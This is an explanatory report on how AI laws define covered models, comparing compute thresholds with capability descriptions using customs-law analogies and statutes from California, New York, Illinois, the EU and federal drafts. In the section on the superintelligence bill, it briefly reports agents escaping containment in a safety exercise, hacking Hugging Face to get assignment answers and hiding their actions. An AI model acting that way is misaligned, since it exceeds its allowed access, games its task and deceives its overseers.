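# Functional Descriptions and Numeric Thresholds for Defining Covered AI Systems

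## Numbers and descriptions as legal definitions, and how customs law works

A law that places safety duties on AI developers has to define its *covered systems*, the AI models or systems to which those duties apply. A company that has just trained a model needs to know whether the law covers it, and so whether the company must, for example, publish a safety plan or report serious incidents to a regulator. Legislators can set a numeric threshold, usually for the amount of computation used in training, or describe in words what a covered system can do, and some laws do both.

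*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024), a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how an unclear definition harms companies and the public. Cautious companies comply with rules that don't apply to them, while others unintentionally break rules that do and face penalties. The public bears the expense of extra enforcement and lawsuits, and is less protected from the risk that prompted the law.

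### Numeric thresholds and functional descriptions

*Training compute* is the total number of operations that computers perform to train a model. The usual unit is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second together perform 10^19 a second, and reach 10^26 in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. A *numeric threshold* is a legal cutoff set at a measured quantity, such as the 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act or the 10^26 in several American measures.

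A developer can do that calculation before training starts, because it depends only on the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. The developer can therefore tell whether a planned model will cross the threshold, and a regulator can later check the calculation from the same facts.

A *functional description* is legal wording that covers a thing by what it does, what it can do or what people use it for. A *capability description* is a functional description that covers an AI model by what it can do, such as give someone with no scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. What a model can do differs from what people use it for, because a model may have an ability that no customer has ever used.

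Legislators can leave a capability description general, so that a regulator or court has to decide later whether a given model fits it, or they can tie it to a score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks or questions. A benchmark score is a number, as training compute is, but it measures the model's performance rather than what went into the model. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that developers generally cannot measure a model's capabilities until they have trained it. Both kinds of description are therefore awkward for any duty that should begin before or during training.

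Training compute matters to legislators only as a *proxy*, a measurable feature that stands in for the property they want to regulate. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models may be more dangerous, so compute is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Either link can fail. A definition based on capability avoids the first link but still depends on the second, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws might be used only by people who repair them.

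A legal definition that uses a proxy for risk can be wrong in two ways. It is *over-inclusive* when it covers items that do not pose the risk. For example, a threshold of 10^26 training operations would cover a weather-forecasting model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, even though that model could not write a computer virus or explain any chemistry. A definition is *under-inclusive* when it misses items that do pose the risk. The same threshold would miss a model with dangerous hacking skills if a more efficient training method let its developer train it with only 5 × 10^25 operations.

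A fixed number can also become outdated and cover too little or too much. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computation, so a compute threshold tends to miss more of the systems it was meant to cover. American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s came to cover too much. Officials had defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second, ordinary commercial machines soon reached that speed, and the Clinton administration had to revise the figure repeatedly to avoid harming American computer makers.

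Capability descriptions can also cover too many systems or too few. A phrase like "able to assist with chemical weapons" could be read broadly enough to cover an AI chemistry tutor for schoolchildren. A model with the forbidden ability can go unregulated in practice if the regulator's tests fail to reveal that ability.

A legislature can narrow an over-inclusive rule with an *exclusion*, wording that removes some items the rule would otherwise cover. For example, it could cover every model above 10^26 operations except those that only forecast the weather. But the boundary of an exclusion can also be unclear. If a forecasting model can also answer written questions about its forecasts, someone has to decide whether the exclusion still applies.

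### How a tariff schedule works

Laws on advanced AI are only a few years old, and courts have had few chances to interpret their definitions. Customs law has a much longer record with the same drafting choices. A country that taxes imports at different rates has to sort everything that arrives at its borders, and importers have a direct financial interest in the result.

A *tariff schedule* is a legal document that divides goods into categories and gives each category a number, the *tariff code*, and a rate of tax, the *duty*. Congress enacted the current American schedule, the Harmonized Tariff Schedule, which took effect in 1989. The U.S. International Trade Commission (USITC), a federal agency, maintains and publishes it. A separate agency, U.S. Customs and Border Protection ("Customs"), interprets and enforces it. The schedule's upper levels follow an international system that the World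 Customs Organization administers, according to the USITC's *About Harmonized Tariff Schedule (HTS)*.

The broadest categories are the headings, which have four-digit numbers and total more than 1,220, according to the USITC's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQS) about Tariff Classification*. Six-digit and then eight-digit subheadings divide them further. The eight-digit subheading determines the duty, and two further digits serve only for statistics. An importer has to find the right heading first and may then look only at the subheadings beneath it. The USITC gives the example of a purebred dog. A search for "purebred" turns up a subheading for breeding animals, but it falls under a heading for horses, asses, mules and hinnies, so the dog belongs under "other live animals".

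Most headings end in a residual class of this sort, labeled "Other". These classes give every import a place in the schedule, even products invented after Congress enacted it. The schedule also has exclusions. For example, a note at the start of the chapter containing the heading on knives excludes articles with ceramic blades, so a kitchen knife with a ceramic blade is classified with ceramics.

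Numbers and functional wording can appear in the same branch of the schedule. The lines for one kind of electrical cable, which the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Cyber Power Systems (USA) Inc. v. United States* (2026) reproduces, run roughly as follows:

- 8544.42: conductors for a voltage not exceeding 1,000 volts, fitted with connectors
  - 8544.42.20: "of a kind used for telecommunications" (no duty)
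  - 8544.42.90: other (2.6 percent)

An engineer can measure the voltage with an instrument, but deciding whether the cable is of a kind used for telecommunications requires an argument about what such cables are for. The outcome can change the duty by far more than 2.6 percentage points. From May 2019, Chinese cables under 8544.42 faced an additional duty of 25 percent, except for telecommunications cables worth more than 35 cents and no more than two dollars each. An importer therefore owed nothing on a one-dollar Chinese cable if it counted as a telecommunications cable, and 27.6 percent if it did not. The additional duty applied by tariff code, so a classification that Congress had devised for one purpose determined liability under another rule.

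### Names and uses

Tariff lawyers divide headings into two types, and the Federal Circuit's *SC Johnson & Son Incorporated v. United States* (2021) gives the standard definitions. An *eo nomine* provision (Latin for "by that name") describes an article by a specific name, such as "toaster". A use provision describes articles by their principal or actual use. Under an *eo nomine* provision, the importer has to show that the product is the named article. Under a use provision, the evidence concerns how people use the product. For most use provisions, the test is *principal use*, the use of that class of goods that exceeds any other single use.

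The boundary between the types is less clear than the definitions suggest, because some names imply a use. American courts treat "toys" as a use provision, reasoning that people use toys for amusement. They have declined to treat "household articles" that way, because the phrase describes where the objects are found but not what they do. Plain names also cause disputes. Moroses (2025), in *Fed. Circ. Says Planners Can't Be Diaries For Tariff Purposes*, reported an appeal in which the trial court and the appeals court disagreed about whether weekly and monthly planners are diaries.

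A capability description is closer to a use provision than to a name. But principal use concerns how a whole class of goods is ordinarily used, while a legislator worried about biological weapons cares about what a model could do, even if nearly all its customers use it to draft emails.

### From the border to the courts

An importer declares a code when the goods arrive. Customs then fixes the final classification and the duty, a step called liquidation. An importer who wants certainty can ask Customs for a binding ruling in advance. After liquidation, the importer has 180 days to file a protest, which officials at the port or at headquarters consider.

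If Customs denies the protest, the importer can sue in the Court of International Trade, a federal court in New York. The court has nine authorized judgeships, whose holders serve for life, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Court of International Trade* (2025). It decides the classification afresh, on evidence the parties present. But the customs lawyer Sandler explains in *The Intersection of the CIT with the Agencies, the CAFC and the International Tribunals* that Customs' decision carries a presumption of correctness, so it stands unless the importer brings evidence to overcome it.

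The judge first decides what the words of the tariff provision mean and then whether the goods fall within them. The loser can appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which interprets the words without deferring to the trial judge but overturns findings of fact only for clear error. Disputes over phrases are often questions of law, so they are more open to a second full hearing than disputes over measurements, which are mostly questions of fact. Specialist judges do disagree about phrases. By Sandler's count, the Federal Circuit decided five classification questions in 2009 and reversed the trade court on two of them, though five is too few to support a reversal rate.

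The lawsuits are few, but each can cover many shipments. Plaintiffs filed 292 cases in fiscal year 2025, according to the U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of International Trade* caseload table, and 99 of them challenged denied protests. Those 99 cases involved 836 protests and 5,041 entries of goods.

### Antidumping orders

In fiscal year 2024, 128 of the court's 252 new cases contested decisions on antidumping and countervailing duties, which are another branch of trade law, while 94 contested denials of protests.

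Dumping is the sale of foreign goods in the United States at less than fair value. An *antidumping order* imposes an extra duty to offset it. The Federal Circuit's *Fedmet Resources Corporation v. Magnesia Carbon Bricks Fair Trade Committee* (2026) summarizes the process, which usually begins when American producers of a competing product petition the Department of Commerce. If Commerce finds dumping and the USITC finds that it has injured an American industry or threatens to, Commerce issues the order. Countervailing duty orders work in much the same way for goods subsidized by a foreign government. These duties are separate from the tariff schedule, so each order needs its own description of the goods it covers, called the *scope*. An importer can ask Commerce to rule on whether a product is within the scope, and can challenge the ruling in court. In February 2026, for example, Bloomberg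 Law's *Shelf Dividers Ruled Outside Flexible Magnet Duties' Scope* (2026) reported that orders on flexible magnets did not cover a retailer's magnetic shelf dividers because the magnets inside them do not flex.

In one respect, scopes are more like AI laws than tariff headings are. Every import belongs under some heading, but a product can fall outside a scope, just as a model can fall outside a law's definition of a covered system. The producers who want the duty propose the first version of the scope's wording. They have reason to draft it broadly, and they know the product well enough to anticipate at least some of the ways around it. An order can last a long time, but Commerce must revoke it after five years unless Commerce and the USITC find that ending it would probably bring the harm back, according to a USITC (2026) notice on electrical steel.

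### Why customs disputes are a useful test

The people who argue over these definitions are experts with money to spend, and they have probably paid someone to look for weaknesses in the wording. Manufacturers and importers know their goods, domestic rivals know the competing goods, and the government has lawyers who handle little else. Sandler assumes that parties go to court only where the sums at stake, or the value of a precedent, justify the cost. The sums can be large. In December 2025 Fox News reported that Customs had assessed roughly $2.6 billion in antidumping and countervailing duties since January 20 of that year.

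Manufacturers can also redesign goods to avoid a duty. If the duty stops at a certain thickness or chemical composition, they can make the product slightly thinner or alter the recipe, much as a developer could plan a training run to finish just below 10^26 operations. An importer who redesigns a product and reports it truthfully makes none of the false statements or omissions covered by the evasion statute that the Federal Circuit describes. False declarations are still fairly common. HSToday's *CBP Uncovers Record $1 Billion in Duty Evasion* describes investigations in 2026 that found more than $1 billion in additional duties owed, and it lists misclassification among the schemes that Customs investigates. That total reflects both dishonesty and enforcement effort, so it is weaker evidence about which kind of wording works better than court decisions on honestly described goods.

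Title 28 of the U.S. Code (2009) requires the Court of International Trade to support a final decision in a contested case with findings of fact and conclusions of law, or with an opinion that gives its reasons. Section 257 of the same title, *Publication of Decisions*, keeps the decisions open to inspection. Readers can therefore see which words were disputed and what evidence resolved the dispute.

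Court opinions overrepresent definitions that fail, though. Nobody sues over an obvious classification, such as whether a toaster counts as a toaster, and courts don't rule on a numeric limit that importers simply obey. The opinions are therefore better evidence of how both types of definition fail than of how often they do.

Customs law is only an analogy for AI regulation, and the two differ in at least two ways. Customs officers can cut open a cable or weigh a brick, and the brick will be the same next year, whereas a developer can give a model new abilities by training it further after release. Mistakes in customs classification are also easier to correct. An importer who wins in court can recover the duty with interest, but a refund cannot remedy the harm done by a dangerous model that the definition failed to cover.

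## What AI laws say: the definitions in force and proposed

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on advanced AI that use the same number, 10^26 training operations, to decide which models they cover. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the figure to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. Biden's officials had written a description of dangerous models, and the order gave companies the number to use until officials worked out how to apply that description. The state laws use the number without most of the description.

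### The "dual-use foundation model" of 2023

The order required companies to tell the federal government about their work on "dual-use foundation models". Such a model had at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), had learned from broad data, and was useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threatened national security, the economy or public health. The order's examples included helping non-experts make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using the dangerous ability.

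A company could count its model's parameters but could not easily tell whether the model was good enough at dangerous tasks. Biden's order therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions for reporting. Until the Secretary did so, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. The biological threshold is presumably lower because a specialized biology model can be worrying at a much smaller size. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule with the same 10^26 threshold in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so companies used the interim thresholds to work out whether they had to report for as long as the order lasted.

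### California's two tiers

California's *SB 53*, signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

"Foundation model" is a functional description. The model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to many distinct tasks. The weather-forecasting model from the previous section, with its 2 × 10^26 operations, would probably fall outside California's law because it produces only forecasts. This would be less clear if the developer had also built it to answer written questions. So even the law that relies most heavily on a number also depends on a description that someone could dispute.

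The act puts its duties on people and companies, so it also defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on it. Because the definition includes developers who intend to pass the threshold, it can cover them during the training run, before they reach it.

The same wording matters for companies that adapt other people's models. If a start-up downloads a free model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^22 more, the model's total is above the threshold. But the start-up performed only a tiny share of those operations and does not appear to be a frontier developer. In Illinois, Senator Mary Edly-Allen proposed an amendment that expressly covered this situation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) would have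 relieved the original developer of responsibility for a version modified by someone else, and would have made whoever modified it a frontier developer only if they also met the definition. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315 Engrossed* does not contain these provisions.

California's second tier, the "large frontier developer", covers frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a short report with each new model, including details such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. Only large ones must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. A start-up that has raised three billion dollars from investors but has no revenue yet could train the most powerful model in the world and still have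 only the lighter duties.

Most of the language about dangerous abilities appears in the act's definition of "catastrophic risk". That term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. This definition does not affect whether the act covers a model. The operation count and the developer's revenue determine whether a developer must have a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses the thresholds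 for those capabilities.

According to the findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind them. But it acknowledged that the definition may miss some risks, because models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need another law. For now, the act encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents involving smaller foundation models.

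The act also hints at why its drafters preferred a number. It instructs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions each year, based on factors including whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can check it. An operation count does well on all three, and a capability description does badly on at least the first.

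These updates are supposed to keep the definition at "the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which is a different aim from covering dangerous models. If a model that led the field in 2025 could help someone make a weapon, a similar model in 2029 presumably could too, even if a hundred others had overtaken it. Until it is updated, the 10^26 threshold will cover more and more models that are behind the frontier. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceeded the threshold when Illinois acted, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

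### New York before and after its amendments

The first version of New York's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), known as the RAISE Act, did more to cover small but capable models. It defined a frontier model as one that either used more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million or was made by "knowledge distillation" from such a model at a computing cost above $5 million.

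Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives it much of the larger model's ability for a fraction of the computation. It is an obvious way for a model below a compute threshold to acquire a dangerous capability. The act covered distillation with a mix of numbers and description, since it counted only techniques that gave the smaller model "similar or equivalent capabilities". Lawyers could have argued in court over whether that description fit a distilled model that matched the larger one at programming but was much weaker in biology.

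The cost figures also caused a problem, because they made the effective compute threshold depend on rental prices. The act measured cost by the average published price of renting computers in the United States when training began, and counted only the final training run. If the chips from the previous section, which sustain 10^15 operations a second, rent for three dollars an hour, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours and costs about $83 million. That is under the $100 million floor, so the effective threshold would be about 1.2 × 10^26. If the rental price fell to two dollars, the threshold would rise to about 1.8 × 10^26 without any change to the law.

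The distillation clause also affected fewer companies than it appeared to, because the act's duties fell only on a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computation for training frontier models. A small company that spent six million dollars distilling someone else's model would have had no duties under the act, even though the result counted as a frontier model. The clause mainly affected large developers that distilled their own models or a rival's.

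Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but attached a memorandum objecting that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with the legislature on changes, which she signed on March 27, 2026. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

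The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original definitions with California's, almost word for word. It removed the cost floor, so a cheap training run above 10^26 operations now counts. It also removed the distillation clause, so a distilled model counts only if its own training passes 10^26. The test for a large developer is now revenue of $500 million instead of spending on computation, which favors well-funded companies with few sales. If the start-up with three billion dollars and no revenue trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, the computation alone would cost about $167 million at three dollars a chip-hour, enough to make it a large developer under the 2025 text. Under the amended act it would be only a frontier developer, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties only against large developers.

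The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the scopes of the California and New York laws as identical apart from a few qualifiers in New York's. The New York act covers a model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in the state. It also exempts Empire AI, a research consortium, and accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. Because the university exemption covers only academic research, a university that sold access to a frontier model could probably not rely on it for that business.

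Illinois followed in the summer of 2026 with SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. The act uses thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and also takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that has worked out how the law applies to it in one of the three states can therefore reuse most of that analysis in the other two.

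### Federal drafts with the same number and different words

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It reused the 10^26 threshold but added a revenue floor. A company would have needed more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year to be a frontier developer, and more than $500 million to be a large one. For three years, the draft would also have displaced state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. A company with no revenue could therefore have trained a model well above 10^26 and perhaps had no obligations under either federal or state frontier rules.

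Obernolte introduced a successor in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It went to committee as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill has no revenue floor for ordinary frontier developers, but its upper tiers require both revenue and spending, so heavy spending without sales is still not enough to reach them. A large developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue over the past 36 months and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A Commerce Department official could raise these figures, and the compute threshold, by regulation.

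The 10^26 threshold stayed the same from text to text, but the drafters kept rewriting the descriptions. California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "expert-level assistance" with a weapon. Both House texts refer instead to assistance that is "not publicly available", and the FRONTIER Act also lists cyber weapons. New York's 2025 version used the term "critical harm" and required 100 deaths or serious injuries, while the later texts require more than 50.

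Such changes can alter the result. If a model revealed an elementary but secret step in making a nerve agent, the House wording would fit better than California's, because the help is secret but not expert-level. If another model explained published chemistry as well as a good professor, it would be providing expert-level assistance. But California excludes the risk from information that people can already find in "substantially similar" form outside a foundation model, so someone would have to decide whether a textbook is similar enough to the model's explanation.

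Some governments let officials set the compute threshold instead of writing it into the statute. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the training compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26. The Trump administration went further in an executive order on voluntary oversight of frontier models. According to Crowell & Moring, the order gives no compute figure for the models it covers and leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency. Because participation is voluntary, companies risk less from the uncertainty than they would under a law with fines.

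### The European Union's presumption

The European Union's AI Act uses a functional description as the legal test and a numeric threshold as evidence that a model meets it. A company applies the Act's definitions in several steps.

1. **General-purpose model.** Article 3(63) covers AI models that display significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many kinds of products. Models still in research or prototyping before release are outside the definition. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, issued guidelines in July 2025 that treat more than 10^23 training operations, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as an indication that a model belongs here.

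2. **High-impact capabilities.** Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* places a general-purpose model in a stricter class, models "with systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Evaluators are to use appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks.

3. **The presumption.** The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 operations. The provider, meaning the company that offers the model, must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will.

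4. **Rebuttal.** With its notice, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to substantiate the argument. If the Commission rejects it, the model stays in the stricter class.

5. **Designation.** The Commission can also place a model in the class by its own decision, even if the model used less than 10^25 operations. It can act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a panel of independent scientists.

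For designations, the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the act. They include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the computation used. Some have little to do with capability, such as the model's reach in the European market, which the annex presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

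A provider must wait at least six months after a designation decision before asking the Commission to reconsider it, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. It is unclear whether the Commission has ever designated a model below 10^25 because of its capabilities, so the part of the act that relies most on description may not have been used yet.

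The European definition has the same problem as California's updates, a standard that changes over time, but here the change is built into the legal test. A model that only matches the best systems of two years ago does not match the most advanced ones today, however well it can find flaws in a hospital's software. Article 3(64) also doesn't specify how close to the most advanced models a model must be. If three companies are slightly ahead of everyone else, the fourth could argue that its model doesn't match theirs.

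The EU's numeric threshold, meanwhile, has not changed. When the leading models use more than 10^26 operations, a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 may be far behind them, yet the law still presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. Its provider must then rebut the presumption to avoid duties that the description alone would not impose. California's law covers only developers above 10^26 operations and gives them no chance to rebut. In the EU, a provider above 10^25 can try to rebut the presumption, but a provider below that threshold may still be covered.

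### A ban that relies on description

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which has not become law. The bill defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers a system that shows, or could easily be modified to show, capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. The second covers a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the American government. Neither definition contains a number. The phrase about easy modification closely resembles one in Biden's order.

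The bill's legal consequences would be much heavier than those of the state laws. It would permanently ban developing or deploying such systems, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has safety rules in place, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A ban that covers too much makes ordinary products illegal, while an overly broad transparency law only makes a few companies write unnecessary reports.

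The main definition could already cover products on the market. The sponsors' wording requires "a broad range" of domains or tasks, not all of them, and it is unclear which humans are the standard. Today's leading models translate, write code and answer exam questions better than most adults, so a prosecutor could make a case now if the standard were an average person, but the case would be harder if it were the best specialist in each field.

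Common Dreams reported that the bill would also prohibit programs that can subvert shutdown commands. This provision could cover more existing systems. When Sanders announced the bill, he referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the models tried to hide their actions. A system that can escape a test environment might well be able to resist shutdown too, although the two abilities are different.

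Sanders's public case for the bill is partly about existing systems. He argued that AI companies admit they don't fully understand the technology, that it is escaping their control, and that it would be irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. The sponsors may therefore intend the definition to cover some existing systems. This is a better defense of the policy than of the drafting, because a company still could not tell from the definition which of its current products it would have to withdraw.

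### Two invented models

The table compares the main definitions. The last column shows who first decides on coverage and, if the law allows it, who can review or change that decision.

| Measure | Number | Description | Exclusions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; upper tier over $500 million revenue | Foundation model: broad data, general output, many tasks | None in the definition of frontier model | Developer, then attorney general and courts |
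| New York RAISE Act, 2025 text | Over 10^26 and over $100 million computing cost; distilled models over $5 million | Distilled model with capabilities similar to its teacher's | University research | Developer, then attorney general and courts |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | University research; Empire AI | Developer, then state financial regulator, attorney general and courts |
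| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | None in the definition of frontier model | Developer, then attorney general and emergency management agency |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Over 10^26; revenue over $50 million, upper tier over $500 million | Same as California | Companies with revenue of $50 million or less | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Over 10^26; upper tiers by revenue and AI spending | Same as California | None in the definition of frontier model | Developer; Commerce official can raise the figures |
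| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25 | Capabilities matching the most advanced models | Research and prototyping before release | Provider notifies; Commission decides |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Interim 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | High performance at tasks that seriously threaten security or health | None for models with safeguards | Secretary of Commerce |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | None in the definition of superintelligence | Human-level or better across a broad range; or able to disempower humanity | None in the sponsors' definition | New federal regulator sets rules for ending the pause |

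Suppose a company with 40 employees and $20 million in revenue uses 3 × 10^25 operations to train a general-purpose chatbot that is somewhat behind the leading ones. None of the American measures that use a 10^26 threshold would cover the chatbot, regardless of the company's size, because its training compute is less than a third of that threshold.

The same chatbot is at three times the European Union's threshold, so the law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission within two weeks. Having low revenue does not exempt the company. It could submit benchmark results showing that the model performs worse than the best ones, and it might well succeed, but it would have to pay for the tests and the lawyers, and the Commission could disagree. The superintelligence bill would probably not cover the chatbot if "human cognitive performance" meant expert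 performance, but the company might have to shut its product down if the phrase meant the average person's performance.

Suppose another company uses only 10^24 operations to distill a leading model into a small one that is nearly as good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The California, New York and Illinois definitions and both House texts would not cover it, because 10^24 operations is one percent of the American threshold.

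New York's abandoned clause was meant for models like this, but it would probably have missed this one too. At three dollars a chip-hour, the final training run costs about $830,000, well below the clause's $5 million floor. The clause would not have covered even a more expensive distilled model if its developer had not spent $100 million on training frontier models. Biden's order would not have covered this model under its interim threshold. The model's hacking ability fits the order's description well, but a small distilled model might not have had the tens of billions of parameters that the description also required.

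European law could cover the small model, even though the presumption does not apply at 10^24. The legal test is capability, so if the model matches the most advanced ones in every area, it belongs in the stricter class and its provider should notify the Commission. A provider that did not want to notify could point out that the model excels only at hacking. The model would then enter the stricter class only if the Commission designated it under Annex XIII, and an official or one of the panel's scientists would first have to notice what it can do.

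## What legal theory predicts about numbers and descriptions

The small hacking model trained with 10^24 operations is below every American threshold, and European law may reach it only after someone has found out what it can do. Legal scholars wrote about this kind of trade-off decades before anyone regulated AI. They usually call a precise command a *rule* (a speed limit of 55 miles per hour) and an open-ended one a *standard* ("drive at a reasonable speed").

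### When lawmakers settle the details

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is settled. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a court or agency settles much of the content of a standard afterwards. Complexity is a separate matter, so a statute that listed passing scores on 40 hacking tests would still be a rule, though a complicated one. A capability description tied to a benchmark is therefore a rule in Kaplow's sense. The EU's "high-impact capabilities" is closer to a standard, because someone still has to decide how good a model must be to match the most advanced ones.

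Rules usually cost more to write, because lawmakers have to do the research in advance. Standards cost more to use, because each company has to predict an official's decision and the official then has to make it. Kaplow concludes that rules make more sense when the same kind of case comes up often. Suppose a regulator would spend $5 million researching and writing a numeric threshold, and $500,000 writing a general description. Applying the threshold to a model then costs everyone involved a combined $20,000, compared with $400,000 for the description. The threshold costs $4.5 million more upfront but saves $380,000 per model, so it is cheaper overall from the twelfth model on. The models also have to be fairly similar, or the regulator will have researched the wrong questions.

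Frontier AI has produced few cases so far. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimated that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Five companies with two runs each would produce ten cases a year. If the threshold stayed useful for three years, those cases would easily repay its cost. But if new training methods forced the regulator to redo the research every year, ten cases would save only $3.8 million, and the description would be cheaper. A number becomes more worthwhile as more models need a decision. The forecast that Crowell & Moring reported implies that more than 50 new models a year will exceed 10^26 between 2027 and 2030.

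Kaplow also expects people to follow the law more closely when they can easily find out what it requires. A start-up with no lawyers can compare the computation planned for its training run with a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it may just guess what a phrase like "serious risk to security" means.

### Pilots, dogs and poor fit

These costs do not include mistakes about which models the law should cover. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) illustrates the problem with three versions of a law meant to retire airline pilots before they become dangerous. One version bars anyone from flying after their sixtieth birthday, as American aviation rules then did for commercial pilots. Another bars anyone who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. The third uses tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

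Diver judges each version on three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have a clear, shared meaning, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results that lawmakers intended. The age limit is transparent and accessible, but it grounds some safe pilots and lets some unsafe ones fly. The phrase "unreasonable risk" seems to match the goal, but people will disagree about what it means. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but they are hard to use.

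A threshold of 10^26 operations is like the age limit of 60 for pilots, and the description in Biden's order is like "unreasonable risk". Lawmakers might try to improve the description by listing relevant factors, as the EU did in Annex XIII. Diver thinks such lists help little unless the factors are weighted, and Annex XIII gives no weights. Lawmakers might instead add exceptions to the threshold. But an exception for healthy pilots over 60 requires a definition of "healthy". "Reasonably healthy" is vague, and a requirement to lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes has little to do with flying.

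Diver thinks the right level of precision varies from law to law. Clear wording matters more where people can easily hide violations, because it makes enforcement easier. Where mistakes about coverage are very harmful, a more flexible or detailed test may be worth the trouble. Both conditions apply to advanced AI, since a developer can keep quiet about what its model can do, and failing to cover a dangerous model could be disastrous.

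Two of the patterns Diver describes don't fit AI legislation very well. He expects legislatures to prefer vague wording, because many members have to agree and a specific number sharpens their disagreements. California, New York and Illinois all chose a number, perhaps because Biden's officials had already picked one to copy. Diver also finds that policymakers write outright prohibitions more precisely than licensing standards, yet the bill to ban superintelligence has one of the vaguest definitions.

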